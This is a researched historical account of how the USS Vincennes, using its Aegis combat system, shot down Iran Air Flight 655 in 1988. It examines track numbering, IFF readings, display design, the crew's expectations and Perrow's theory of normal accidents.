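# The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655: interactive complexity in the Aegis combat system

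## How the Aegis system worked, and what interactive complexity means

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a US Navy guided-missile cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The aircraft was an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas, in southern Iran, to Dubai. Two missiles hit it seven minutes after take-off, while it was still climbing inside a civil air corridor. The crew of the Vincennes, who were also fighting Iranian gunboats, believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

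The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a warship's radar, computers, displays and missiles. Aegis recorded its data on magnetic tape, which engineers at a Navy laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, used to reconstruct the flight second by second, along with most of the buttons operators had pressed. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the official inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, used this reconstruction to compare what the sensors had measured with what the crew remembered. The tapes show that the aircraft climbed continuously, although several crew members testified that they had seen or heard of its altitude falling.

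The case still attracts study largely because few accidents leave so full a record of both the machine's data and the operators' testimony. The record has two gaps. Analysts could not recover the console actions of the captain or the two officers beside him. Dotterway (1992) also notes in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, that nobody taped the voice circuit the crew used for reports inside the ship, so the only record of what they said to one another is their own recollection.

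The USS Sides, a frigate with simpler equipment, was about 18 nautical miles from the Vincennes. Its crew tracked the same aircraft, and its captain judged that it was not a threat shortly before the Vincennes fired. In *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, Rochlin (1990) argues that this contrast makes the shootdown a warning about large, highly automated weapon systems in general.

### Perrow's two terms

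Rochlin drew on the work of Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and later wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow sorted technologies by two properties.

Interactive complexity means that the parts of a system can affect one another in ways its operators neither expect nor see. Parts that don't feed directly into one another can still interact because they share a power supply, a sensor or a room. A fault can therefore show up far from where it began, and not just downstream, as most people expect. For example, a household freezer and a wireless router might sit on the same electrical circuit. If the freezer's motor fails and trips the breaker, the router loses power, and an owner who unlocks the front door through the home network can't get in. The lock still works, but whoever installed it never thought about the freezer,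 and nothing visible from the doorstep shows that the freezer caused the problem.

In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another with too little time or slack to stop an error. Cars driving nose to tail on a motorway are tightly coupled because when the first driver brakes, the driver behind has less than a second to do the same. If the cars were a hundred metres apart, the same tap on the brakes would do no harm.

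A system can be interactively complex or tightly coupled without being both. Perrow's university is complex but loosely coupled, since most of its problems can wait, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow argued that in systems with both properties, small faults will occasionally combine in ways that nobody can work out in the time available. He called the resulting accidents "normal" because he thought even careful staff could not prevent them all. Rochlin applied the idea of coupling to military command, arguing that as technology links units and levels of command more closely, an error in one place becomes harder to contain and repair there. Whether the shootdown was an accident of Perrow's kind depends on how the parts of Aegis and the people at its consoles could affect one another.

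### From radar echo to numbered track

The Navy had built ships like the Vincennes to defend aircraft carriers on the open ocean, where an attacker might first appear hundreds of miles out. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, listed the strengths of Aegis in his endorsement of the Department of Defense inquiry: long-range sensors, fast reaction, the ability to track many targets at once, automatic sharing of data with other ships, and displays that combine information from several sources. He added that the ship loses much of this advantage when it operates close to an airfield. On 3 July the Vincennes was 47 nautical miles from the runway at Bandar Abbas.

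The main sensor was the SPY-1A radar, whose flat panels steer their beams electronically instead of turning. It picked up Flight 655 over the runway at 900 feet and from then on supplied the aircraft's bearing, range, course and speed. Its operators could not judge the size of a contact from any angle, so a 54-metre airliner and a 19-metre fighter looked alike.

Within seconds the command and decision computers, which maintain Aegis's picture of everything around the ship, opened a track. A track is a running file on one contact, identified by a four-digit number and updated with each new measurement. For roughly the first three minutes, while the radar was following the aircraft in a low-elevation mode, the consoles took its altitude from the aircraft's transponder. After that they took it from the radar. The two sources agree. The radar's figure rose steadily to 13,500 feet at impact and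 the transponder's to 12,900 feet a few seconds earlier, so a fault in the altitude data is a very poor explanation for what the crew reported.

Warships that operate together share their tracks over a radio data link called Link 11, so that they can all use the same four-digit track number for an aircraft. In Dotterway's account, each ship or aircraft on the link has its own block of numbers. The unit that enters a track keeps updating it for the others until someone drops it, and a controller manages the traffic. Problems can arise when two ships detect the same aircraft at nearly the same time and each gives it a number.

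Flight 655 was given two track numbers. The Vincennes reported it on the link as 4474, and about a minute later the Sides reported it as 4131. The computers on the Vincennes recognised that the two tracks were one aircraft. They kept the job of reporting it, adopted the number the Sides had used, and sent a message to drop 4474. The computers handled the data without error, but a person at a console had to notice for himself that the aircraft he had been calling 4474 was now 4131. A dropped number could also be reused, and about three minutes later 4474 was back on the link as the label of a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away.

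The commander of the American task force, aboard a flagship in Bahrain, had no usable live data from Link 11, and the Department of Defense inquiry accepted that he could not have checked what the Vincennes told him by radio.

### Friend or foe

To learn what an aircraft was, the crew relied heavily on IFF, short for "identification friend or foe". The ship sends a coded radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code of its own. Aviators call the answer a squawk. The replies come in several modes:

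- Modes I and II are military.
- Mode III serves both civil and military aircraft. Air traffic control assigns each flight a four-digit code; Flight 655 had 6760 and sent it from take-off to impact.
- Mode C accompanies Mode III and gives the aircraft's altitude.
- Mode IV is an encrypted military reply by which forces recognise their own side. It is no help in sorting one stranger from another.

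Dotterway simplifies this by treating Mode II as the mark of an Iranian military aircraft and Mode III as the mark of an airliner, but a Mode III reply was weak evidence that an aircraft was civil. The Department of Defense inquiry stressed that any aircraft can send Mode III. Iranian military aircraft had used Modes I, II and III and had at times flown along the airline routes, and airliners had changed codes in the middle of a crossing. A Mode II reply was much stronger evidence that an aircraft was not civil, since Airbus had never delivered an airliner with Mode II equipment.

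The Vincennes had two ways to send identification friend or foe (IFF) queries, the first of which was automatic. Once a minute, Aegis queried every track between five miles and a set range in Modes I, II, III and C, and the computers recorded each reply under the matching track. The only reply they recorded for Flight 655 during the whole flight was Mode III, code 6760.

The second way was to send queries by hand through a separate control box, the remote control indicator. The box displayed all replies from within a band of distance, called the range gate, without matching them to tracks. The operator had to set the range gate himself. He could also "hook" an aircraft at his console, selecting its symbol to display its data. The hook then followed the aircraft across the screen, but the range gate stayed where he had set it. If he hooked an aircraft over the runway and didn't move the gate,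 then after ninety seconds at 270 knots the aircraft would be almost seven miles away, while the box would still be collecting replies from the airfield.

A military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas would normally have been out of reach, below the ship's horizon. But layers of warm, humid air can trap radio waves near the surface and carry them far beyond their usual range, an effect called ducting. On 3 July a duct about 485 feet deep lay over the strait. The Department of Defense inquiry concluded that the operator had left his gate near the airfield for almost ninety seconds, and that the Mode II reply he connected with Flight 655 could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. If so, the operator attributed a fighter's code to an airliner through a combination of ducting, a parked military aircraft and a gate that did not follow the hook.

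An aircraft's own radar is another clue to its type. The Vincennes carried a receiver, the SLQ-32, that detects and classifies radar signals, and it picked up nothing from Flight 655. This did not help identify the aircraft, because an F-14 can fly with its radar off, and the weather radar of a climbing Airbus sends out a narrow beam that would probably have passed over the ship.

### What the computers decided

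Aegis could apply labels and raise alarms automatically, following rules that the crew switched on in advance, which the Navy calls doctrine. One rule in force on 3 July labelled an unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if it flew above 55,000 feet at between 1,150 and 2,200 knots. Flight 655 never exceeded 14,000 feet or went much beyond 380 knots, so the rule did not apply. Other rules were meant to alert an operator to any inbound aircraft within certain bands of range, one of them from 15 to 30 miles. Flight 655 flew through that band, yet the Department of Defense inquiry recorded that no target set off an alert during the engagement. About a minute after detection, the system did designate the track "tactically significant", a weaker label than hostile.

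An operator labelled Flight 655 "unknown assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast, following a standing order to give that label to every track that originated in Iran. People also made the identification as an F-14. Crowe wrote that Aegis was "never advertised" as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this remained a matter for human judgment. In his account, the computers established that something was there, where it was, how high and fast it was flying, and which transponder replies belonged to it, while people decided what it was and what it intended.

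Crowe's description of the design is accurate, but it omits how much the second job depended on the first. The crew could not see the aircraft, and haze that day limited visibility to a few miles. They knew only what their displays showed and what their colleagues and other ships told them, and the displays did not all show the same information.

### Two kinds of screen

The captain and his senior officers sat before four upright large-screen displays, each 42 inches square, in the combat information center (CIC), the darkened room where a crew monitors the ship's sensors and directs its weapons. The displays showed the area from above, with each contact as a symbol and a short line for its course and speed. Operators could add coastlines, range rings and air routes. They could also attach a tag to any track by typing whatever they chose, up to 24 characters. About four minutes before the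 Vincennes fired its missiles, the operator responsible for the displays typed "F-14" as the tag for Flight 655.

The large screen displays could not show altitude in real time, so an airliner climbing away from a runway and a fighter diving at the ship would make the same mark if they followed the same course at the same speed. A smaller defect was that the display in front of the captain's air-defence adviser drew Amber 59, the air corridor Flight 655 was using, as a single line, although the corridor is 20 miles wide at that point. An aircraft three or four miles from the line was well inside the corridor but could look as though it had strayed.

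An operator read an aircraft's altitude from the character read-out, a small text display on his console. To select the aircraft, he used a trackball to move a marker onto it and pressed a button, or typed its track number on a keypad. The read-out then listed the track's number, identity, grid position, course, speed, altitude, IFF replies, bearing and range, along with a measure of tracking quality. The Department of Defense inquiry's list of these fields has no entry for climb or descent, so an operator who wanted to know which way the altitude was changing had to read the figure, wait, read it again and subtract. Flight 655 gained about 30 feet a second on average. An operator who looked twice, ten seconds apart, would have seen a difference of about 300 feet, if he remembered the first figure and had not selected another track in between.

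The arithmetic is easy in a quiet room, but not everyone who mattered attempted it. The captain, Will Rogers III, did not usually work from his own read-out because he thought his operators were better trained to use it, and during the last minutes he had his console fixed on the gunboats.

### The people in the room

Rogers sat in the middle of the front row. The tactical action officer, who ran the surface battle, sat on his right, and the force anti-air warfare coordinator, whom everyone called by the radio call sign "GW", sat on his left. The operators who dealt with aircraft sat together in an area called air alley.

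| Post | Main work on 3 July | Took orders from |
|---|---|---|
| Captain | Commanded the ship and, by the end, two frigates as well | Task force commander in Bahrain |
| Tactical action officer | Gunboat battle; the ship's course and speed | Captain |
| Force anti-air warfare coordinator ("GW") | Chief adviser on air threats; radio reports to the task force | Captain |
| Anti-air warfare coordinator | Air-defence console; choice of weapon | GW |
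| Tactical information coordinator | Track reports; coordination of Link 11 by voice | Anti-air warfare coordinator |
| Identification supervisor | IFF control box; check against the airline timetable | Anti-air warfare coordinator |
| Missile system supervisor | Guidance radars; last button before launch | Anti-air warfare coordinator |

Other men had narrower jobs. Two talkers broadcast warnings to the aircraft, one on the military distress frequency and the other on the civil one. The CIC officer kept a written timeline at a worktable behind the front row. He had no console but could see GW's read-out over the adviser's shoulder. Crew in a separate compartment, the ship's signals exploitation space, gathered intelligence from radio signals and could speak to the CIC by voice.

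The arrangement in the front row was new. According to Dotterway, the anti-air warfare coordinator usually ran the ship's air picture. But the Vincennes was going to the Gulf to coordinate air defence for the whole task force, so on the voyage out Rogers moved that work to GW, a more senior officer at his side. This left the anti-air warfare coordinator as little more than a console operator. GW now had to judge the air threat and also make the ship's surface and air reports to Bahrain by radio. The Department of Defense inquiry found that this double role reduced his ability to work out for himself what Flight 655 was.

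Rogers commanded "by negation", meaning that his subordinates did what they judged right unless he stopped them. This was quick, but it depended heavily on the quality of the information they passed up to him. Officially, an operator's report went through the anti-air warfare coordinator and then GW, either of whom could compare it with his own read-out, before it reached the captain. In practice, much of the information went by headset. Internal voice net 15 was assigned to the captain, the tactical action officer, the tactical information coordinator and a few others, so a petty officer in air alley could speak directly to the senior officers. On 3 July, many more stations were connected to the net, which weakened the sound until people struggled to hear. The crew had to keep switching between net 15 and its alternate, net 16.

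### The order to fire

Only the captain and the tactical action officer had authority to release weapons, but a launch took several people. The Vincennes fired the Standard SM-2, a missile that in its last seconds homes on radar energy reflected from the target, so one of the ship's guidance radars, or illuminators, had to be pointing at the aircraft. The missile system supervisor had to request an illuminator, the anti-air warfare coordinator or the identification supervisor had to approve the request, and the coordinator had to select a weapon. Aegis rejected any button pressed out of order.

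The tapes show the system rejecting many inputs. In about the last two minutes, the missile system supervisor pressed the button for an illuminator more than twenty times to no effect, because the anti-air warfare coordinator had not completed his part. The coordinator kept pressing "engage", and each time the console prompted him to select a weapon. This was a rare instance of slack in the system, but it was unintended and did not lead anyone to take a second look at the target.

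At 10:24:05 local time Rogers turned the firing key. Three seconds later the anti-air warfare coordinator found the right button, marked for the Standard missile. The supervisor obtained his illuminator, asked the coordinator aloud to confirm the order, and pressed "firing authorize" once he had. The first missile left its rail three seconds after that, seventeen seconds after Rogers had turned the key, and the second missile followed one second later.

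The first missile reached Flight 655 at 10:24:43, eight miles from the ship. Eight seconds later, Aegis assessed the result and sent the anti-air warfare coordinator a message reporting a probable kill. The computers could make that assessment on their own, but their data on what the missiles had hit consisted of a track number, an altitude of 13,500 feet, a Mode III code and the identification the crew had entered.

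## What the crew had been led to expect, May 1987 to July 1988

The crew of the Vincennes labelled Flight 655 an F-14 without being able to see it, and the events of the previous year had made that an easy mistake. Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980. In 1984 Iraq began attacking ships that carried Iranian oil, and Iran attacked neutral shipping in return. Dotterway reports 47 attacks in 1985 and 181 in 1987. Early in 1987 the United States agreed to register eleven Kuwaiti tankers under its own flag and protect them. American commanders in the Gulf worried mainly about mines and diplomatic incidents, since neither side had yet attacked a US warship.

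### The attack on the Stark

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark, which was patrolling the central Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. Iraq was close to being an American ally, and its aircraft flew past American ships so often that the crew saw nothing unusual in this one. The pilot believed his target was inside the zone that Iran had closed to foreign shipping, but the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that American tracking data put the Stark 10 to 15 nautical miles outside it.

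An American radar aircraft reported the fighter to the Stark more than an hour before the first missile struck, according to a May 1988 account in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. Later a radar operator asked permission to radio the pilot, and the tactical action officer told him to wait. When the ship called five minutes later, the first missile was already in the air. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the official inquiry, found that the men on watch had assumed the aircraft would fly "benignly by" and were collecting data for the routine report they would have to file (U.S. Navy, 2018). The technician assigned to the fire-control radar and the close-range gun had left the room on personal business, and the ship never fired a weapon.

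Three days earlier, the destroyer Coontz had responded more firmly to another Iraqi Mirage. When the plane came within 39 miles, the crew challenged the pilot by radio, turned the ship broadside and put a missile on its launcher. The pilot never turned towards the ship. The obvious lesson for a captain in the Gulf was that waiting could be fatal. The Department of Defense inquiry into the loss of Flight 655 listed the attack on the Stark among the grounds for Rogers's decision to fire.

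### Permission to fire first

After the attack on the Stark, commanders received revised rules of engagement, which set out when a ship may use force. Admiral Crowe wrote in his endorsement of the Department of Defense inquiry that captains could act once an aircraft or vessel showed hostile intent, and that they "do not have to be shot at before responding".

This was largely a change of emphasis. The U.S. Naval Institute account quotes Sharp's finding that the old rules already allowed the Stark to defend herself without taking the first hit. *U.S. Navy begins inquiry into Stark incident* (1987), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reports that days after the attack the admiral in charge of the American ships said the rules had not changed and added, "We are not out here to shoot down aircraft indiscriminately". The Stark's crew had the authority to fire but had not expected to need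 it. By the summer of 1988 captains had much the same authority, but they had been pointedly reminded of their duty to use it, and the 37 deaths on the Stark showed what could happen if they did not.

The rules still required a captain to identify an aircraft positively before declaring it hostile and engaging it, unless it showed hostile intent or committed a hostile act. A standing order for the force also listed ways to get a pilot's attention if he ignored the radio: lock on with fire-control radar, shoot flares, flash lights, train the guns, or fire warning shots. A pilot would notice a radar lock-on only if his aircraft had equipment to detect it, which airliners do not normally carry.

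A passage of the same order, dated September 1986, described suicide attack as the most serious threat and said it would most likely come from a craft that seemed to be operating normally until it struck. A captain who took this seriously could not be much reassured by an aircraft that behaved like an airliner. Intelligence staff had also reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who ran the gunboats, were training pilots for suicide missions.

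### The fighting of 18 April 1988

On 14 April 1988 the frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts struck an Iranian mine. Four days later American forces attacked two Iranian oil platforms in retaliation, and Iran responded with warships, gunboats and aircraft. By evening the Americans had sunk or badly damaged two Iranian frigates and a missile boat. Eleven F-4 fighters took off from Bandar Abbas during the day. One kept closing on the cruiser USS Wainwright despite repeated warnings, and the Wainwright damaged it with missiles. Crowe noted that the F-4s that threatened American ships that day sent no IFF replies of any kind.

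Most of this fighting took place in the waters where the Vincennes would meet the gunboats in July. Fighters from Bandar Abbas joined the surface battle and ignored radio calls, and Rogers later cited this precedent as one of his reasons for judging Flight 655 hostile.

It also brought his ship to the Gulf sooner. On 20 April the Navy pulled the Vincennes out of a fleet exercise, and five days later the ship sailed from San Diego. According to Dotterway, it was sent mainly to counter Silkworm missiles, for which Iran was building launch sites near the strait, and secondarily to respond to the fighters at Bandar Abbas. Because the ship left early, the crew missed two exercises that ships bound for the Gulf normally completed.

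The crew had never been in combat, but they trained on the way. In an exercise in the Philippines on 9 May, they defended the ship against 17 attacking aircraft, with ordinary air traffic nearby, and distinguished the attackers from all other aircraft. The Department of Defense inquiry recorded that they had separated friend from enemy mainly by Mode IV, their own side's encrypted reply. The exercise therefore gave them little practice at telling an Iranian fighter from an Iranian airliner.

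### The warnings about F-14s

The staff of the joint task force in Bahrain sent the Vincennes several intelligence messages in June. On the 18th they warned of changing flight patterns at Bandar Abbas, where fighters had begun patrolling in pairs, and of plans to refit some F-4s with bombs and missiles. On the 20th they wrote that Iran was "clearly working hard to develop an anti-shipping capability". On the 26th they reported that F-14s had moved to Bandar Abbas from their home base at Bushehr. At least one, and possibly two or three, had arrived the day before.

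An F-14 patrol flew from Bandar Abbas every day from 25 June to 2 July. On three of those days, including the last two, it ran from 10:30 to 12:30 local time. Flight 655 took off at 10:17 on 3 July. American ships challenged no F-14s between 2 and 17 June but had challenged seven by 2 July, when the cruiser USS Halsey warned one away.

The last warning concerned the 4 July weekend. Iraq had won a series of victories, and the task force staff expected Iran to retaliate. According to the Department of Defense inquiry, the message to ships was to expect Revolutionary Guard attacks on shipping. Crowe recalled a warning of "some type of unusual assault", but he also said that American and Muslim holidays inevitably produced such reports.

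The crew also had intelligence that Iranian F-14s had been using Mode II, code 1100. An operator who saw that code had a reason to report an F-14 and not just a military aircraft. The inquiry thought, however, that a C-130 transport or an F-4 could have sent the same reply.

These reports justified vigilance more than they justified fear of an F-14 attacking a ship. The F-14 was a fighter built to shoot down other aircraft, and the message of 26 June described the deployment as a threat to allied aircraft. There was no record of an Iranian F-14 bombing a ship, which would have required it to come within about two miles. F-4s firing Maverick missiles had carried out the last confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping, in February. However, Crowe wrote of Iranian efforts to fit both F-14s and F-4s with missiles for use against ships, and Rogers told Dotterway the same.

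David Carlson, captain of the Sides, also knew the F-14s were there but weighed the threat differently. He accepted the report that Flight 655 was an F-14 but judged it harmless, partly because he knew of no precedent for an F-14 attacking a ship. He gave this account in a later U.S. Naval Institute article that is sharply critical of Rogers.

On the Vincennes, GW admitted that expectation had influenced him. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and endorsed the Department of Defense inquiry, recorded that GW cited the 4 July warning, the F-14 deployment, the earlier sightings of Mode II code 1100, an Iranian patrol aircraft to the west and the battle with the gunboats. GW was a formal party to the investigation and had reason to show that his judgment was well founded. Still, he had the first three in mind before the airliner took off.

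### Airliners from an enemy airfield

Civil air traffic over the same waters was also heavy. Eighteen commercial air routes covered at least half of the Gulf, and 1,775 airline flights passed through Oman's control centre in one week that July. Bandar Abbas was the only active airport in the southern Gulf shared by Iranian airliners and military aircraft. Flight 655's route, Amber 59, had a lower limit of 4,500 feet and was 20 miles wide over the strait and 10 miles wide further south.

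The task force had a standing order to label every track from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy". The order did not authorise anyone to fire, but it meant that an airliner leaving Bandar Abbas was presumed to be an enemy until someone on the ship found grounds to reclassify it. Ten civil flights were scheduled to leave Bandar Abbas on 3 July.

Crowe relied on this label to argue that the mistaken F-14 report was not decisive. Even without that report, he wrote, the aircraft would have remained an assumed enemy and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. The argument may excuse the operator who reported an F-14, but it makes the standing order look worse. Crist disapproved of the word "all" in the order and said he would have the guidance corrected.

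The crew had information that could have identified Flight 655 as an airliner. On 28 June the task force sent its ships airline schedules for the first time, and copies were in the CIC, where the senior officers and the identification supervisor looked at them regularly. The schedule showed Flight 655 leaving Bandar Abbas at 9:50 on Tuesdays and Sundays, and 3 July was a Sunday. The flight left 27 minutes late, but it was still the only scheduled civil flight that fitted, because the next was not due to leave the airport until 12:40.

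Crews had little other help in identifying airliners. The task force's briefing for new arrivals described the civil air picture as "very complex but ordered" and told crews to be concerned about any aircraft that departed from the normal pattern, but it did not cover specific routes or schedules. Ships relied on notes that other ships passed on for the IFF codes airliners used. Each ship had one radio that could reach civil aircraft, tuned to the international distress frequency, and retuning it to hear air traffic control could take an hour. The same briefing warned that airliners would not answer on the military distress frequency, so silence on that frequency was not evidence of hostility.

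Ships rarely challenged airliners. Of the 150 challenges they issued between 2 June and 2 July, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. But challenging the wrong aircraft could be dangerous. On 8 June the frigate USS Halyburton ordered a British Airways flight near Dubai to turn, and the pilot obeyed and narrowly missed another civil aircraft. The American embassy sent a letter of apology.

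### A new man at the air-defence console

Rogers gave GW's enlarged role to the officer he considered his best in air defence, who had spent five years on the ship. This left the anti-air warfare coordinator's console to an inexperienced officer who had trained on the job and had not completed the Navy's formal qualification for the post. Rogers certified him as qualified. The Department of Defense inquiry found that everyone else on the air-defence team was experienced and qualified.

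Although the post now carried less responsibility, Crist concluded that putting an inexperienced man in it removed a check on the information sent up from air alley. The inquiry also found that the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, thought he was a weak leader and had begun to take the lead in his place.

Crist did not blame Rogers for this. The crew had rehearsed the new arrangement in two rounds of exercises in May, and Crist thought Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen how it would perform under stress.

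### The gunboats

On 2 July Revolutionary Guard gunboats attacked a Danish ship, the Karama Maersk, and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery drove them off with a warning shot. At about 7:00 the next morning the Montgomery's crew saw seven gunboats approach a Pakistani merchant ship, and soon counted thirteen. The commander of surface operations sent the Vincennes north to investigate, with its helicopter scouting ahead. At 9:45 the helicopter's crew reported that boats had fired at them, and the Vincennes headed north at high speed with the Montgomery under its control.

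At 10:09 Rogers asked permission to open fire. The task force commander asked him to verify that the boats were not leaving, and Rogers replied that they were closing on his two ships. Rogers received permission at 10:11. At 10:13 (06:43 Greenwich time) both ships opened fire.

Accounts differ on how far the Iranians forced this battle. The Department of Defense inquiry accepted that the boats had shown hostile intent by turning towards the American ships, and Crowe held that Iran had started the fight. The later article from the U.S. Naval Institute points out that the helicopter pilot admitted under oath to flying closer to the boats than his orders allowed. It also cites Crowe's 1992 testimony to Congress that the boats turned towards the Vincennes at 10:12. If Crowe remembered the time correctly, they turned a minute after Rogers received permission to fire and three minutes after he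 reported them closing, when the Vincennes was already inside Iranian waters. But the captain of the Montgomery told the inquiry that two boats had manoeuvred erratically and appeared to close.

Rogers said he had gone north to bring the helicopter back under the protection of his missiles. He also said that fast boats attacking together could rake a ship's upper decks with rockets and gunfire. Carlson, whose crew already thought Rogers too aggressive, saw no sense in using an Aegis cruiser to chase small boats armed with light weapons.

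The battle made an air attack seem more plausible to the men in the CIC, regardless of who had started it. Iranian fighters had flown from Bandar Abbas during the last surface battle, in April, and the crew were now fighting Iranian forces in the same area. Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas four minutes after the first shots.

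## The seven minutes of Flight 655

Flight 655 took off at 0647Z and the first missile hit it at 0654Z. The Z means Greenwich Mean Time, which Rear Admiral Fogarty's team used for its log. Iran was three and a half hours ahead, so the take-off was at 10:17 and the shootdown at 10:24, in the local time used in *The Vicennes incident*, a paper in the Naval Postgraduate School's archive. In Dubai, the flight's destination, which is four hours ahead of Greenwich, the shootdown was at 10:54. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* and *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history (Cox 2018), use clocks three hours ahead of Greenwich and put the take-off at 9:47. The times below are in Iranian time.

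Fogarty's team compiled the log from the Aegis tapes, the ships' written logs and the testimony of the men on watch. They had to estimate some of the times, so the order of events within a minute is not always certain. The warnings to the aircraft are the best-documented words spoken that morning, because the ship recorded its external radio channels.

### Take-off to the first warning, 10:17 to 10:19

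When the Vincennes detected Flight 655 over the runway, 47 miles away, the only aircraft on its screens labeled as an enemy was an Iranian P-3, a patrol plane 62 miles to the west. The crew was already watching the P-3 because such planes can find ships and pass their positions to an attacker. Within a minute, seven operators had also selected Flight 655's track on their consoles.

The crew began talking of fighters almost at once. GW and the man broadcasting on the civil distress frequency both believed they had heard a report of F-14s from the signals exploitation space, the ship's intelligence compartment. Another operator thought someone there had said that planes had scrambled, and the tactical information coordinator remembered hearing of a possible F-4. The operator in the compartment denied reporting an F-14. The Department of Defense inquiry concluded that the first alert had probably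 come from the compartment, and that the crew believed it had in any case. If so, some of them were already thinking of F-14s before anyone read out a military code.

The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable at his console when the track first appeared, but missed the entry for Flight 655. Cox blames the darkness of the room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure. The half-hour time difference may have mattered more than its size suggests. If the ship's clocks ran three hours ahead of Greenwich, as the times in the American accounts imply, they read 9:47 at take-off. The timetable gave 9:50 in Iranian time, so the flight would have looked almost on time if the supervisor forgot to convert, and 27 minutes late if he converted correctly.

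By 10:18 the airliner was 44 miles away, at 2,500 feet and 232 knots. The Vincennes called the P-3 on both the military and the civil distress frequencies, addressing it as "Iranian P-3" and giving its course and speed. The pilot answered that he was on a search mission and would stay clear. This reply from an Iranian military crew must have made the next aircraft's silence more noticeable. In the same minute the airliner's track number changed from 4474 to 4131, which is relevant to the later reports of a descent.

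At 10:19 the anti-air warfare coordinator ordered warnings to the new track. The first went out on the military frequency when the aircraft was 40 miles away.

### The Mode II reading

At about 10:20 the identification supervisor announced over the internal net that the aircraft was a possible F-14. His control box, which displayed replies without matching them to tracks, had shown a Mode II reply with code 1100, which the crew's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. General Crist's endorsement records the supervisor's words as "breaks as F-14". Many people in the combat information center (CIC) remembered hearing the report.

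Aegis never recorded a Mode II reply from the aircraft. The tactical information coordinator queried it again after the announcement and got only Mode III. The check was sensible and its result was correct, but it could not show whether the aircraft was civilian or military, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III. He then reported the track to other ships as an F-14.

The inquiry attributed the reading to the position of the range gate. The supervisor had left it near the airfield for almost ninety seconds, so the reading may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Crist called this plausible but said nobody could verify the source.

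The ninety seconds ended at about 10:19, but the supervisor remembered seeing the code three or four minutes before the engagement, when the aircraft was at 9,000 feet near the south-eastern corner of Qeshm Island. According to the tapes, it did not reach 9,000 feet until about 10:22. The operator who broadcast on the military frequency also remembered a single Mode II reply, but at 20 miles, which would have been later still and well after the F-14 report. The gate explanation works only if the supervisor saw the code early and misremembered when, or if he had still not moved the gate when he looked again. The first is easy to believe, given how many other details the crew misremembered.

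The inquiry also noted that an Iranian C-130 transport was sending Mode I, code 11, which an operator might confuse with Mode II, code 1100. But the radar picked up the C-130 only as the missiles were leaving the ship. Its signal may have strengthened someone's memory of a military code, but it is a poor explanation for a report made four minutes earlier.

An air controller remembered seeing Mode II on his character read-out, although the computers had no Mode II reply to display. He and the identification supervisor also remembered the Mode III code as 6675 instead of 6760, and a third man remembered only that it began with 66. The ship's written report that evening repeated 6675. The inquiry attributed this to imperfect recall. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, a code in the 6700s indicated a commercial aircraft, so anyone who misread the code as 6675 at the time missed another clue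 that the plane was commercial. Men on the USS Sides, a frigate 18 miles away, remembered 6700, 6707 and 6710, which were also wrong but in the 6700s.

### The tag, the turn and "possible COMAIR", 10:20 to 10:22

GW reported an inbound Iranian F-14 to the task force commander in Bahrain when the aircraft was 32 miles away, adding that it had ignored a warning. At about the same time, the operator in charge of the wall displays typed "F-14" beside the track. From then on, the captain and his senior officers saw that label whenever they looked up, with no indication of how the identification had been made.

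The surface battle was also getting harder. At 10:20 the forward gun jammed with a round in the chamber as a group of gunboats closed in. The tactical action officer put the rudder over by 30 degrees at 30 knots to bring the after gun to bear. The ship heeled sharply, books and loose equipment fell from the desks and consoles, and the lights in the large screen displays flickered. Cox writes that film shot by a Navy camera team aboard shows confusion among the crew, with cheering and shouting. The commander of surface operations ordered Captain Rogers to take control of the Sides, in addition to the frigate he was already directing.

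At 10:21, with the aircraft 28 miles away, GW told Bahrain that the Vincennes would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned. The task force commander agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. A radar plane launched from the carrier Forrestal had joined the data link by then, but it never detected the airliner with its own sensors and could not correct the identification.

In the same minute, one officer noticed that the track was climbing slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet. He jumped up and told Rogers and GW "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. He had read the altitude correctly, since the Vincennes reported 8,500 feet over the link that minute, and his conclusion was right. But he had offered it only as a possibility, and Rogers acknowledged him with a raised hand, which could have meant that he accepted the point or only that he had heard it. Admiral Crowe noted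 in his endorsement that nobody else in the room questioned the F-14 label.

The aircraft came within 20 miles of the ship late in the minute 10:22. GW asked to engage, but Rogers held back because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft that would identify it as a fighter. The anti-air warfare coordinator remembered getting permission at this point to illuminate it with a guidance radar, which might have made a fighter pilot turn away. But Aegis was still rejecting the missile system supervisor's requests for a radar, and did not assign one to the aircraft until after Rogers had turned the firing key. Besides delaying the launch, the wrong button presses seem to have prevented a warning that the crew thought they had given, although an airliner could not have detected it.

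### The last ninety seconds

At a range of 16 miles, Aegis recorded the aircraft at 11,230 feet and 371 knots. The tactical information coordinator correctly remembered it at 11,000 feet at 15 miles. After that, he used every gap on the internal net to update the senior officers and began to report that the altitude was falling. GW remembered hearing continuous reports of a descent and passed them on. According to Crowe's endorsement, the inquiry concluded that only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a falling altitude and the decision to fire.

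GW also remembered the aircraft veering towards the frigate Elmer Montgomery after Rogers ordered the illumination. The tapes show no such turn. The recorded course stayed between about 209 and 211 degrees from 10:22 to impact.

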